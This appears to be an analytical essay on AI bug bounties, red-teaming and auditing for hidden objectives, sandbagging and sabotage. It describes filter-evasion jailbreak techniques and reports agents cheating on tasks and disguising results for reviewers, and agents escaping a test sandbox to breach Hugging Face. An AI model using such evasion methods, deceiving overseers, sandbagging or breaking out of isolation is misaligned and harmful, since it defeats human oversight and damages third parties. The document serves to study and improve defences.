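OpenAI explains that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Fixing them often takes substantial research, and the company says reports submitted through its form are more useful to its researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the safety bounty similarly requires a report to describe a problem that clear steps could fix, because OpenAI wants to pay for bug fixes and not for suggestions for improving its products.

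This is a good reason not to pay for every strange answer, but a weaker reason not to pay for reports of flaws the developer can't fix. The developer may still want to know about a bias before a bank uses the model, and the 2020 proposal for AI bounties already allowed rewards for flaws with no fix.

Google gave more detailed reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of its first year of rewarding generative AI bugs. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its harm to others is hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it couldn't find clear rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. It also suspected that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks.

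The argument about a user's own session is convincing for rude jokes but not for weapons, which would harm other people. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly solved the problem of duplicates by fixing the questions in advance and reserving their top prizes for techniques that get answers to nearly all of them. Few entries are likely to qualify for a top prize, so the judges have few of those to compare. For partial successes, OpenAI may pay smaller amounts, and Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on the answers' detail and accuracy. Because the questions are fixed, the bounty can't reveal a danger the developer hasn't thought to ask about.

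Google also found reports of rare behaviour hard to confirm. When its staff couldn't reproduce a failure, even with a clear video of it, they couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the failure happened only once in a hundred attempts. A judge who tries 20 times to reproduce a one-in-a-hundred failure has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. An automated test could easily make that many attempts with a single prompt, but not with a long conversation or a task that takes an agent an hour. Small differences between models, or in their hidden instructions, can also make a failure disappear.

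Google said it planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other failures that its bug bounty excludes. That would move the work from open review closer to paid central review.

### Confidentiality

Secrecy makes some sense for jailbreaks, because a developer may need months to fix one and attackers could use it in the meantime. Anthropic also wants a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating. But under its non-disclosure agreement, entrants need permission to discuss even jailbreaks that Anthropic has resolved, as well as the safeguards, the models they tested and who else took part. Without permission, they may say only that the program exists and that Anthropic selected them.

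Google asks for time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". These terms are easier to offer when the bounty excludes jailbreaks and most reports concern flaws that engineers can repair.

The stricter terms keep out researchers who need to publish, and they stop hunters from learning which techniques others have already tried. They also mean that only the developer can report how a program is going. A developer could publish the number of entrants, the hours they spent, the reports they sent and the reasons for rejection without revealing any techniques.

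### What Google and Anthropic have reported

Google's bounty for generative AI received more than 140 reports in its first year and paid out over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. This works out to roughly 23 changes, at a little over $2,000 each. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Payouts in the second year were therefore several times those in the first, though it is unclear from the totals how much of the increase came from more reports and how much from larger rewards. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied to some AI reports before the new program, capped rewards at $13,337.

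Anthropic has published more about the effort behind its results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's 2024 bounty, which invited 405 people to attack a model protected by classifiers. These are separate AI filters that check prompts and answers against written rules about what the model may discuss. Entrants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could win up to $15,000.

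Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the entrants worked for about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No entrant found a valid jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, no entrant got answers to more than six questions.

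One entrant seemed to have succeeded but had benefited from a mistake in how Anthropic ran the system. After the filter flagged an answer, entrants could still receive up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments that a model produces). Engineers testing the filter alone would have missed this flaw, so the bounty was useful even though it produced no universal jailbreak. The protected model also refused far more requests than later versions did, including harmless ones, so the result is weak evidence about a product that people would want to use.

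In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on newer systems. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got a system to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Because the systems received different amounts of testing, they also divided the number of vulnerabilities found by the number of queries.

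| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in similar detail to an unprotected model |

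The combined filter appears to have halved the rate of high-risk finds, but there were few finds. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, the second would still have two or fewer of the 15 finds about a quarter of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward structure before testing the two-stage system, so that system's rate isn't strictly comparable.

Some successful attackers split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that a filter that checked only the answer would not flag it. Anthropic designed the combined filter in response to these attacks.

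These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. A bounty that counted only whether the model agreed to answer would have overstated the danger of these attacks, which is a good reason to score the detail and accuracy of what hunters extract, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic's final design added a check on the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of testing this design, nobody found a jailbreak that got highly detailed answers to every question. The design also had the lowest rate of high-risk findings of all the systems tested.

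### Six rewarded reports at OpenAI

Much less information is public about OpenAI's safety bounty. A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticised the program for having rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount OpenAI offers.

Both figures are plausible. A few days after the public launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* listed two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payment of $500. If $250 is the minimum, an average of $250 means that OpenAI paid the minimum every time in those three months. The two rewards Quinn found must date from before that period, and OpenAI may have paid them before it opened the program to the public. That would help explain why the post says the bounty started in July 2025, although OpenAI only announced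 it on 25 March 2026. On these figures, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 for all six reports.

OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty, or between 11 and 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The safety bounty rewarded two a month if it started in late March, or about one every two months if it started the previous July. The comparison probably makes the safety bounty look worse than it is, because OpenAI may transfer reports between the programs. For example, a report about using a hijacked agent to break into somebody's account could be counted in the security total.

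OpenAI requires attacks in which someone else's text hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time. Other failures must be consistently reproducible, with an exception for high-impact flaws that don't occur every time. The post also objects to the 50% requirement, but it overstates the rule by applying it to failures in general, even though it quotes the exception.

But the objection is strong for the very attacks that the 50% rule covers. Suppose an attacker puts hidden instructions on a web page that 100,000 people's agents read, and the instructions work 1% of the time. About 1,000 people would lose their data, even though the success rate is one-fiftieth of what OpenAI requires. An attacker who can easily reach many victims doesn't need a reliable attack. A threshold based on expected harm, such as the success rate multiplied by the number of people exposed, would reflect the danger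 better, though judges would find it harder to apply.

The post similarly argues that a terrorist group seeking weapons might need a jailbreak to work only once. But the case for requiring reliability is stronger here. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expertise can't tell whether a scientific answer is correct and need help with many separate steps. A jailbreak that occasionally works on one question helps them much less than one that works throughout. An occasional success could still be enough for an expert who is missing one piece of information.

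Several of the post's recommendations would be inexpensive, such as advertising bounties inside developers' chatbots and publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. The post also calls for easier entry to the private programs, which favour people with relevant experience. Gray Swan found that its best attacker was a lawyer, which supports this, but a developer testing biological safeguards has more reason than most to be careful about whom it admits.

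### What a low count can mean

The forum post suggests three explanations for the six rewards: OpenAI's systems may be mostly robust, too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be judging reports strictly to save money. Its author considers robustness the most likely. The count itself gives no reason to prefer that explanation. The expected number of accepted reports is

failures within scope × share that hunters find and report × share of those that the judges accept.

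Very different values can produce the same result, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Failures within scope | Found and reported | Accepted | Rewarded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust system | 7 | 95% | 90% | 6 |
| Hardly anyone searches | 200 | 5% | 60% | 6 |
| Strict judges | 50 | 60% | 20% | 6 |

After six rewards, the robust system has at most one failure left that the bounty would cover. The neglected system still has at least 190 that nobody has reported. In the case with strict judges, OpenAI has received reports of 30 failures and rejected 24 of them. These figures exclude failures outside the bounty's scope, which could be numerous in all three cases.

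Robustness may not be the whole explanation. In Gray Swan's contests, people hijacked every model they attacked, although those models lacked some of the defences that real products have. The rewards also give hunters little reason to search. A hunter with a one-in-ten chance of earning $250 has an expected reward of $25, which justifies only half an hour of searching if she values her time at $50 an hour. A larger reward is possible, but someone who looked at the recent average wouldn't expect one.

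She can also earn far more by looking for security holes in the same products. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top security reward to $172,000 with bonuses, 23 times the top safety reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average, and hunters now earn extra for reliably demonstrating a flaw. If hunters respond as they did when Google raised its rewards in 2024, some will move to the better-paid work, and reports to the safety bounty could fall even if OpenAI's products are no safer.

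OpenAI could rule out some of these explanations by publishing how many people had searched, for how long, and how many reports it had rejected for each reason. Many rejected reports of real but irregular failures would suggest that the acceptance rules were responsible, while almost no reports at all would suggest either a lack of interest or a robust system. OpenAI could then distinguish between those two by planting failures, since people would find them if they were searching.

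Anthropic's low counts are more informative because the company measured how long hunters searched. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours leaves considerable doubt about how hard they are to find. If hunters found them at a steady average rate of one every 570 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one attacker, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in that time. The calculation also treats all hours as equal, although the best attacker may achieve more in one hour than an average attacker does in a hundred.

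A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Bounty hunters sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding one, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many experts took part, how long they worked or what they were paid, so the experts may have succeeded because of better skills, better tools or more time.

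## What paid reviewers with inside access find

Unlike bounty hunters, some paid reviewers can examine a model's weights, its training data or the company's records. In experiments with planted failures, this access has helped reviewers find things that outsiders could hardly have recognised. But one team that looked inside five models for signs of sandbagging misjudged most of them.

### What each kind of access adds

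Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of information that a company could open to reviewers, from output probabilities to board minutes. The table gives the main kinds, each with an example of a failure it can reveal.

| What reviewers get | What they can do with it | A failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | Look for patterns that accompany lying or a hidden aim | A model that gives false answers although it has the right ones |
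| Permission to train the model further | Show it a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps | Sandbagging |
| Training data | Search for material that could have taught an unwanted behaviour | A high test score that the model owes to having seen the questions |
| Logs and reasoning text | Reconstruct what an agent did, step by step | An agent that cheats on a task and leaves this out of its final report |
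| Versions without safeguards | Ask forbidden questions and get answers | Dangerous knowledge behind a refusal |
| Staff and internal documents | Compare the company's claims with its records | A safety test that the company announced but never ran |

One kind of access rarely replaces another. Reviewers can't tell from a model's weights that the company skipped a test, or from the test records that the model was sandbagging. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving general auditors the company's policies and its personnel and financial records, while technical evaluators study weights and red-teaming logs in rooms with no outside network. This protects trade secrets, but someone still has to combine the two groups' findings. Even a company's own staff, who have the deepest access, don't see everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the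 Wild* (2026) points out that users encounter behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests.

More access is not always worth much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results depended on the task:

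- To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the inside.
- To notice when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, inside access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, it helped a lot to see one internal layer, but further layers added little. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, more access did not always help, whereas a larger auditor did.

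Someone checking a lending system for bias may therefore do better to ask for more data than for the weights, but a reviewer who suspects the developer of doctoring the evidence has much more reason to insist on access to the model's internals. These trade-offs between data and access may not hold for frontier models, since the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. The auditors also learned from labelled examples of the failure, which don't exist for unknown failures.

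### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover what a model had secretly learned to do. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second system that scores answers by estimating how much people would like them. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained a language model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

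*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model first on artificial documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as preferring answers that recommended a film or gave numbers with needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to act on the biases and to hide its objective.

One user might notice a film recommendation at the end of an explanation of photosynthesis, and another might notice the decimal places. Both could report these oddities without suspecting that they had the same cause. A bug bounty could collect dozens of such reports without identifying the objective that caused the behavior.

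According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team limited to the programming interface that customers use did not. This is the most direct evidence that inside access can reveal a hidden tendency, but only one team worked without that access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

Anyone with the training data also had an advantage because the documents the researchers used to plant the objective described the biases in plain words. A tendency that arose by accident would probably not be described in the training data, so the experiment may overstate how much searching that data would reveal about natural failures.

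Two techniques also exposed the biases without looking inside the model. When Marks and his colleagues made the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they made it continue a text about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At the second rate, 25 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. However, an ordinary chat window allows neither technique, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the revealing answer. When Sheshadri, Gupta and their colleagues recreated the experiment with another model, training it to resist questioning cut both rates to almost zero. They found an internal pattern that appeared when the model exploited the biases, but they didn't test whether someone who didn't know the objective could work it out from that pattern.

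People can attempt such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes getting around this by having AI agents attempt the same audit many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The most important tools were a search tool for the training data and tools for interpreting the model's internal activity.

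Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would have been enough to reach that rate if somebody could always recognise the right answer. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so many of them may have made the same mistakes. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same audit it used to test them, which may have inflated the results.

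### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

An audit of one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

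| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Results of a broad automated test | No | 30.9% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write many user messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of many answers | No | 51.6% |
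| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. The tools that did look inside raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models, made almost no difference on another, and often made results worse on the models most strongly trained not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sometimes ignored useful evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A human expert might have made better use of the same evidence.

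The public might not have done as well as the best tools, because all three that succeeded control the model in ways that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The fairest estimate for an outsider with only a chat window is 35.5%.

How a model had learned its behaviour affected audit success more than most of the tools did. Half of the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and the best tool succeeded on about 85% of attempts to audit them. The other half had learned from example conversations. The tool's overall success rate was 58%, which implies about 31% for this half. A real model is more likely to learn an unwanted behaviour from examples or rewards than from a written description, so the lower figure may be a better estimate of how often the tool would succeed on real models.

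Different tools also worked better for different behaviours. The broad automated test did slightly worse overall than plain chat, but it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, chat succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts and the broad test in 37. A developer who kept only the tool with the higher average would detect the first behaviour less often.

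### Sandbagging and sabotage

Reviewers looking for sandbagging can also wrongly suspect harmless models. For an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Three other models performed at full ability but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four reviewers had to identify which models were sandbagging.

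In the first round, the reviewers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average.

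Training was still the most useful kind of access. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure what a model can do. This gives developers a more accurate score without having to determine whether the model was holding back.

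The experiment had only one team of reviewers, and the people who trained the models were trying to fool that team. Sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to spot, particularly if the model reasoned about it in writing. It might also be harder to remove than a password deliberately trained into the model.

Paid reviewers did much better against models that did not try to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless models and ran a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before a release. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits classified all five correctly as saboteurs or harmless within two hours. Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

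The automated part of the audit produced about 2,100 transcripts but exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it didn't show up in the averages because even the harmless models sometimes misbehaved. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An outside auditor who received only a summary would probably have missed those two saboteurs.

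The public would have had little chance of noticing those two models. They mainly sabotaged Anthropic's internal work, and clear sabotage appeared in less than 1% of their responses to coding tasks from ordinary users. But we can learn little from the experiment about a saboteur that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

### What outside testers have found in frontier models

Outsiders have had less access to frontier models than the reviewers had in most of these experiments. In January 2026, the deepest outside reviews that Brundage and colleagues knew of had included API queries, some unpublished documents, the model's reasoning text, versions of the model that don't refuse requests, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. The evidence that access to weights and training data helps reviewers therefore comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted the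 failures.

Even with this partial access, reviewers can find failures that users would miss. METR found that AI agents often cheated on difficult tasks, according to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. On tasks of eight hours or more, at least 16% of apparently successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases. METR also analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and found deception in about 25 of them. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer inspection.

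An Anthropic system card (the report that a developer publishes about a new model) describes an agent that cheated on a task and then widened a confidence interval so that the result would "look plausible", while reasoning about how a human would review it. The reasoning text revealed the deception, but someone who saw only the result might have taken the wider interval for a sign of caution.

These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday use, because METR chose demanding tasks and the 44 incidents were not a random sample. But the incidents show why a lack of complaints is weak evidence that agents aren't cheating, since a customer whose program passes its tests has no reason to complain that the agent wrote it only to pass them.

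Private information can also help reviewers anticipate what future models will be able to do, whereas bounty hunters can test only what already exists. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, it extrapolated the capabilities of later models and took into account what OpenAI had privately told it about the company's expectations. This meant METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's word.

### The attack on Hugging Face

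In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence was spread across several organisations, and none of them could explain the failure alone. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

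Bounty hunters could not have found the failure in the Hugging Face incident in advance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the model mainly responsible was for internal research only and was running with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. At that point, the agents seemed to have been looking for the answers to their test, but three investigators with access to OpenAI's records later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them (METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The investigators also examined how the agents had used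 an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack.

OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the attack on Hugging Face. The behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on the company's public products would have classified the agents' actions as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI already had safeguards that could detect the failure but was not using them where the failure occurred.

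The three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, as Goyal and colleagues note. METR and Redwood Research say that, except where they indicate otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The limit on dates may have mattered more. The investigators' report covers 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods start well after May, when OpenAI says the behaviour emerged. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR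 accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Existing rules do little to guarantee that kind of access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not trigger California's reporting duty, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) proposes three access levels that would make such a requirement easier to check. They range from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

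### Narrow tasks, short deadlines and pressure to stay silent

Paid reviewers mostly look for the problems their clients ask about. When developers share non-public information, the reviews concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, according to Brundage and colleagues. These reviews also tend to cover single uses of a system rather than months of everyday use.

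Outside reviewers get only a few days or weeks, and they lose some of that time to faulty interfaces and strict query limits. Some providers substitute a weaker version of the model without notice when their servers are busy, so reviewers could miss a dangerous ability because they were testing the wrong model. In the sandbagging experiment, 240 person-hours were not enough to judge five models on a single question, so a few days with a frontier model can hardly support a broad claim that it has no hidden tendencies.

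Reviewers' dependence on the client also affects what the public learns. System cards often mention outside testers without naming them or describing their methods. When a card reports no problems, readers can't tell whether the testers spent a month with the model's weights or an afternoon with a chat window.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 15 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. More than half had less than a year's experience. Obstacles for employees included resistance and inertia within their organisations, and the testing focused too little on users. Some subtle risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release.

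Earlier research that Ren and colleagues review suggests that an employee who sees a problem might keep quiet because managers want to launch the product on time and raising an ethical concern may put her own position at risk. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, her salary compensates her for the time it takes to write a report, but not for the damage an unwelcome report could do to her career. An outside bounty hunter has less to fear from the developer's managers. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these pressures are, and conditions may differ in other countries.

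### Automated testing

Software can do some of the same work at much lower cost. In automated red-teaming, the developer sets the task and an AI model writes the attacks, so testing doesn't depend on people volunteering or staying interested. Wei, Chen and colleagues claim that their program finds failures at 3.9 times the rate of human experts (*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). The program starts with a set of known attacks, rewrites them repeatedly, and keeps the versions that work better or differ from the rest.

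On GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, the program found 47 failures. Human experts found 12 with the same number of queries, and an existing automated method found 23. A program can send queries far more cheaply than an expert can write them, so on an equal budget it could find more than 3.9 times as many failures as the experts.

There is good reason to doubt that the program is nearly four times as good at finding failures that matter. Its creators built the detector that scores the results, and the program uses the detector's feedback to improve its attacks. A human expert without that feedback would be at a disadvantage, even if her attacks exposed more serious problems.

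The detector is right 89% of the time, so it would produce many false alarms if failures were rare. If 50 out of 1,000 answers contained a failure and the detector were equally accurate on good and bad answers, it would correctly flag about 45 failures and wrongly flag about 105 harmless answers. Wei and colleagues count only failures that they describe as validated, so these false alarms don't refute their total. But somebody has to do the validating, and the number of queries doesn't include that work.

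The program's six categories of failure also include sandbagging and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. The program judges both from prompts and responses, but the British institute's reviewers could not reliably identify sandbagging even with far more evidence. A finding in these categories may therefore be only a suspicious-looking answer. Findings are more believable when the failure is visible in a single output, such as a leak of private data.

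In 2024, OpenAI observed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work. It tried to correct this by rewarding an attacking model both for succeeding and for differing from its own past attacks. Wei and colleagues also require variety, but their program searches within categories people have chosen.

Anthropic has tested automated reviewers on planted failures, which gives a better measure of coverage. One of its agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had already specified, and 88% of its attempts could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours.

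Models can also notice that a test is artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The tests' score for resemblance to real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models exploited flaws in their coding tasks about as often as before, so the unrealistic tests had apparently not been hiding that failure. Realism could matter much more for a model that behaves well only when it notices a test. A developer can easily give its own auditors material from real deployments, but an outsider would often have to guess what a deployment looks like.

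## What ordinary users notice and report

Users routinely see behaviour that never appeared in testing, as Skapars and Manino point out in *BLOOM-WILT* (2026). They also know things about their own work, language and community that testers don't. But most users aren't looking for failures, and when they come across one, they can rarely find out what caused it.

Some users investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use, although nobody assigns them this work and they may not share a goal. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of "everyday algorithm auditing" to case studies by Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and their co-authors, who examined how people detect and question such behaviour.

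### How personal experience guides the search

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how 23 people looked for harmful algorithmic behaviour. The participants first searched Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next two weeks they kept a diary of possible biases they met online, and some of them later discussed a selection of the reports in groups.

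Twenty-two people submitted 160 diary reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. They earned $5 per report for up to six reports but averaged just over seven, so some kept reporting without pay. In 77 reports, the participant described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. The other 83 were not necessarily false alarms, because the researchers had encouraged participants to submit cases they weren't sure about.

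Personal experience strongly influenced where people looked and what they saw. One participant, who described herself as plus-size, noticed the lack of larger bodies in group pictures. Another, who was bisexual, wanted to see more female couples in the wedding photos. A third searched for pictures of maids because of a film about Black domestic workers. Experience could also hide a bias. One participant saw nothing wrong with a page of "beautiful women" who all wore makeup, because she had grown up believing that women should wear it.

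The participants were volunteers, not a random sample of users. None of the volunteers called themselves very conservative, and half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who filled in the form. DeVos and colleagues suspect the topic mattered more to people from marginalised groups. An open call for reports would probably attract a similar mix, so it would cover some kinds of bias much better than others.

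Users can also find problems that experts have missed. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, argue that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. They built IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used system that rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the users found the problems that experts already knew about and some that nobody had flagged before. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a similar tool for generative AI. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion.

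Image systems are unusually easy to audit this way. Google Images shows dozens of results at once, so a user who searches for weddings can see that nearly all of them are Western. A chatbot normally gives one answer at a time, so a user who asks it to describe a wedding has nothing to compare the answer with.

### What users could not establish

Ten of the 23 participants had trouble deciding whether a bias was really there. One said she "really didn't have any solid evidence, it was just a feeling". When a group discussed a report that searching for pretty ear piercings brought up only white women, one member wondered whether the pictures came from a jeweller's advertisement. Another group discussed a user who kept getting YouTube recommendations for videos about male game developers. Without knowing the user's age, gender and search history, they couldn't tell whether YouTube favoured such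 videos in general or was responding to what this user had watched.

In November 2019, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, it reported finding no illegal discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch.

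Customers had good evidence that the partners in some couples received very different limits. They couldn't show that the bank treated equally qualified men and women differently, because that requires records of thousands of applications. The regulator had far better access to such records, but after its verdict a TechCrunch writer objected that its methods fell short of modern standards for auditing algorithms, and users continued to report unequal limits.

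### How users divide the work

Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets about four systems: the Apple Card, Twitter's image cropping, Portrait AI and ImageNet Roulette. Portrait AI redrew people's photographs in the style of old paintings and often made people of colour look white. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that applied labels from a well-known research dataset to users' faces, to expose how offensive the labels could be. The shares and numbers of tweets in the last two columns of the table are calculated from the totals Li and colleagues give.

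| Case | People | Tweets | Share of tweets from people who posted more than once | Tweets offering evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 10,160 | 11,323 | 16% | About 1,100 |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,286 | 2,813 | 30% | About 1,480 |
| Portrait AI | 1,226 | 1,440 | 24% | About 1,040 |
| Apple Card | 1,687 | 2,408 | 39% | About 90 |

The tweets came from many people. Only 6% to 14% of participants tweeted more than once, and they wrote well under half of the tweets in every case. But most tweets contained no investigation. In the cropping case, 69% were mainly emotional reactions, 10% included evidence and 6% included a possible explanation or test. In the Apple Card case, 85% passed on news or drew other people's attention to the dispute. A classifier with 88% accuracy sorted most of the tweets, so these shares are approximate.

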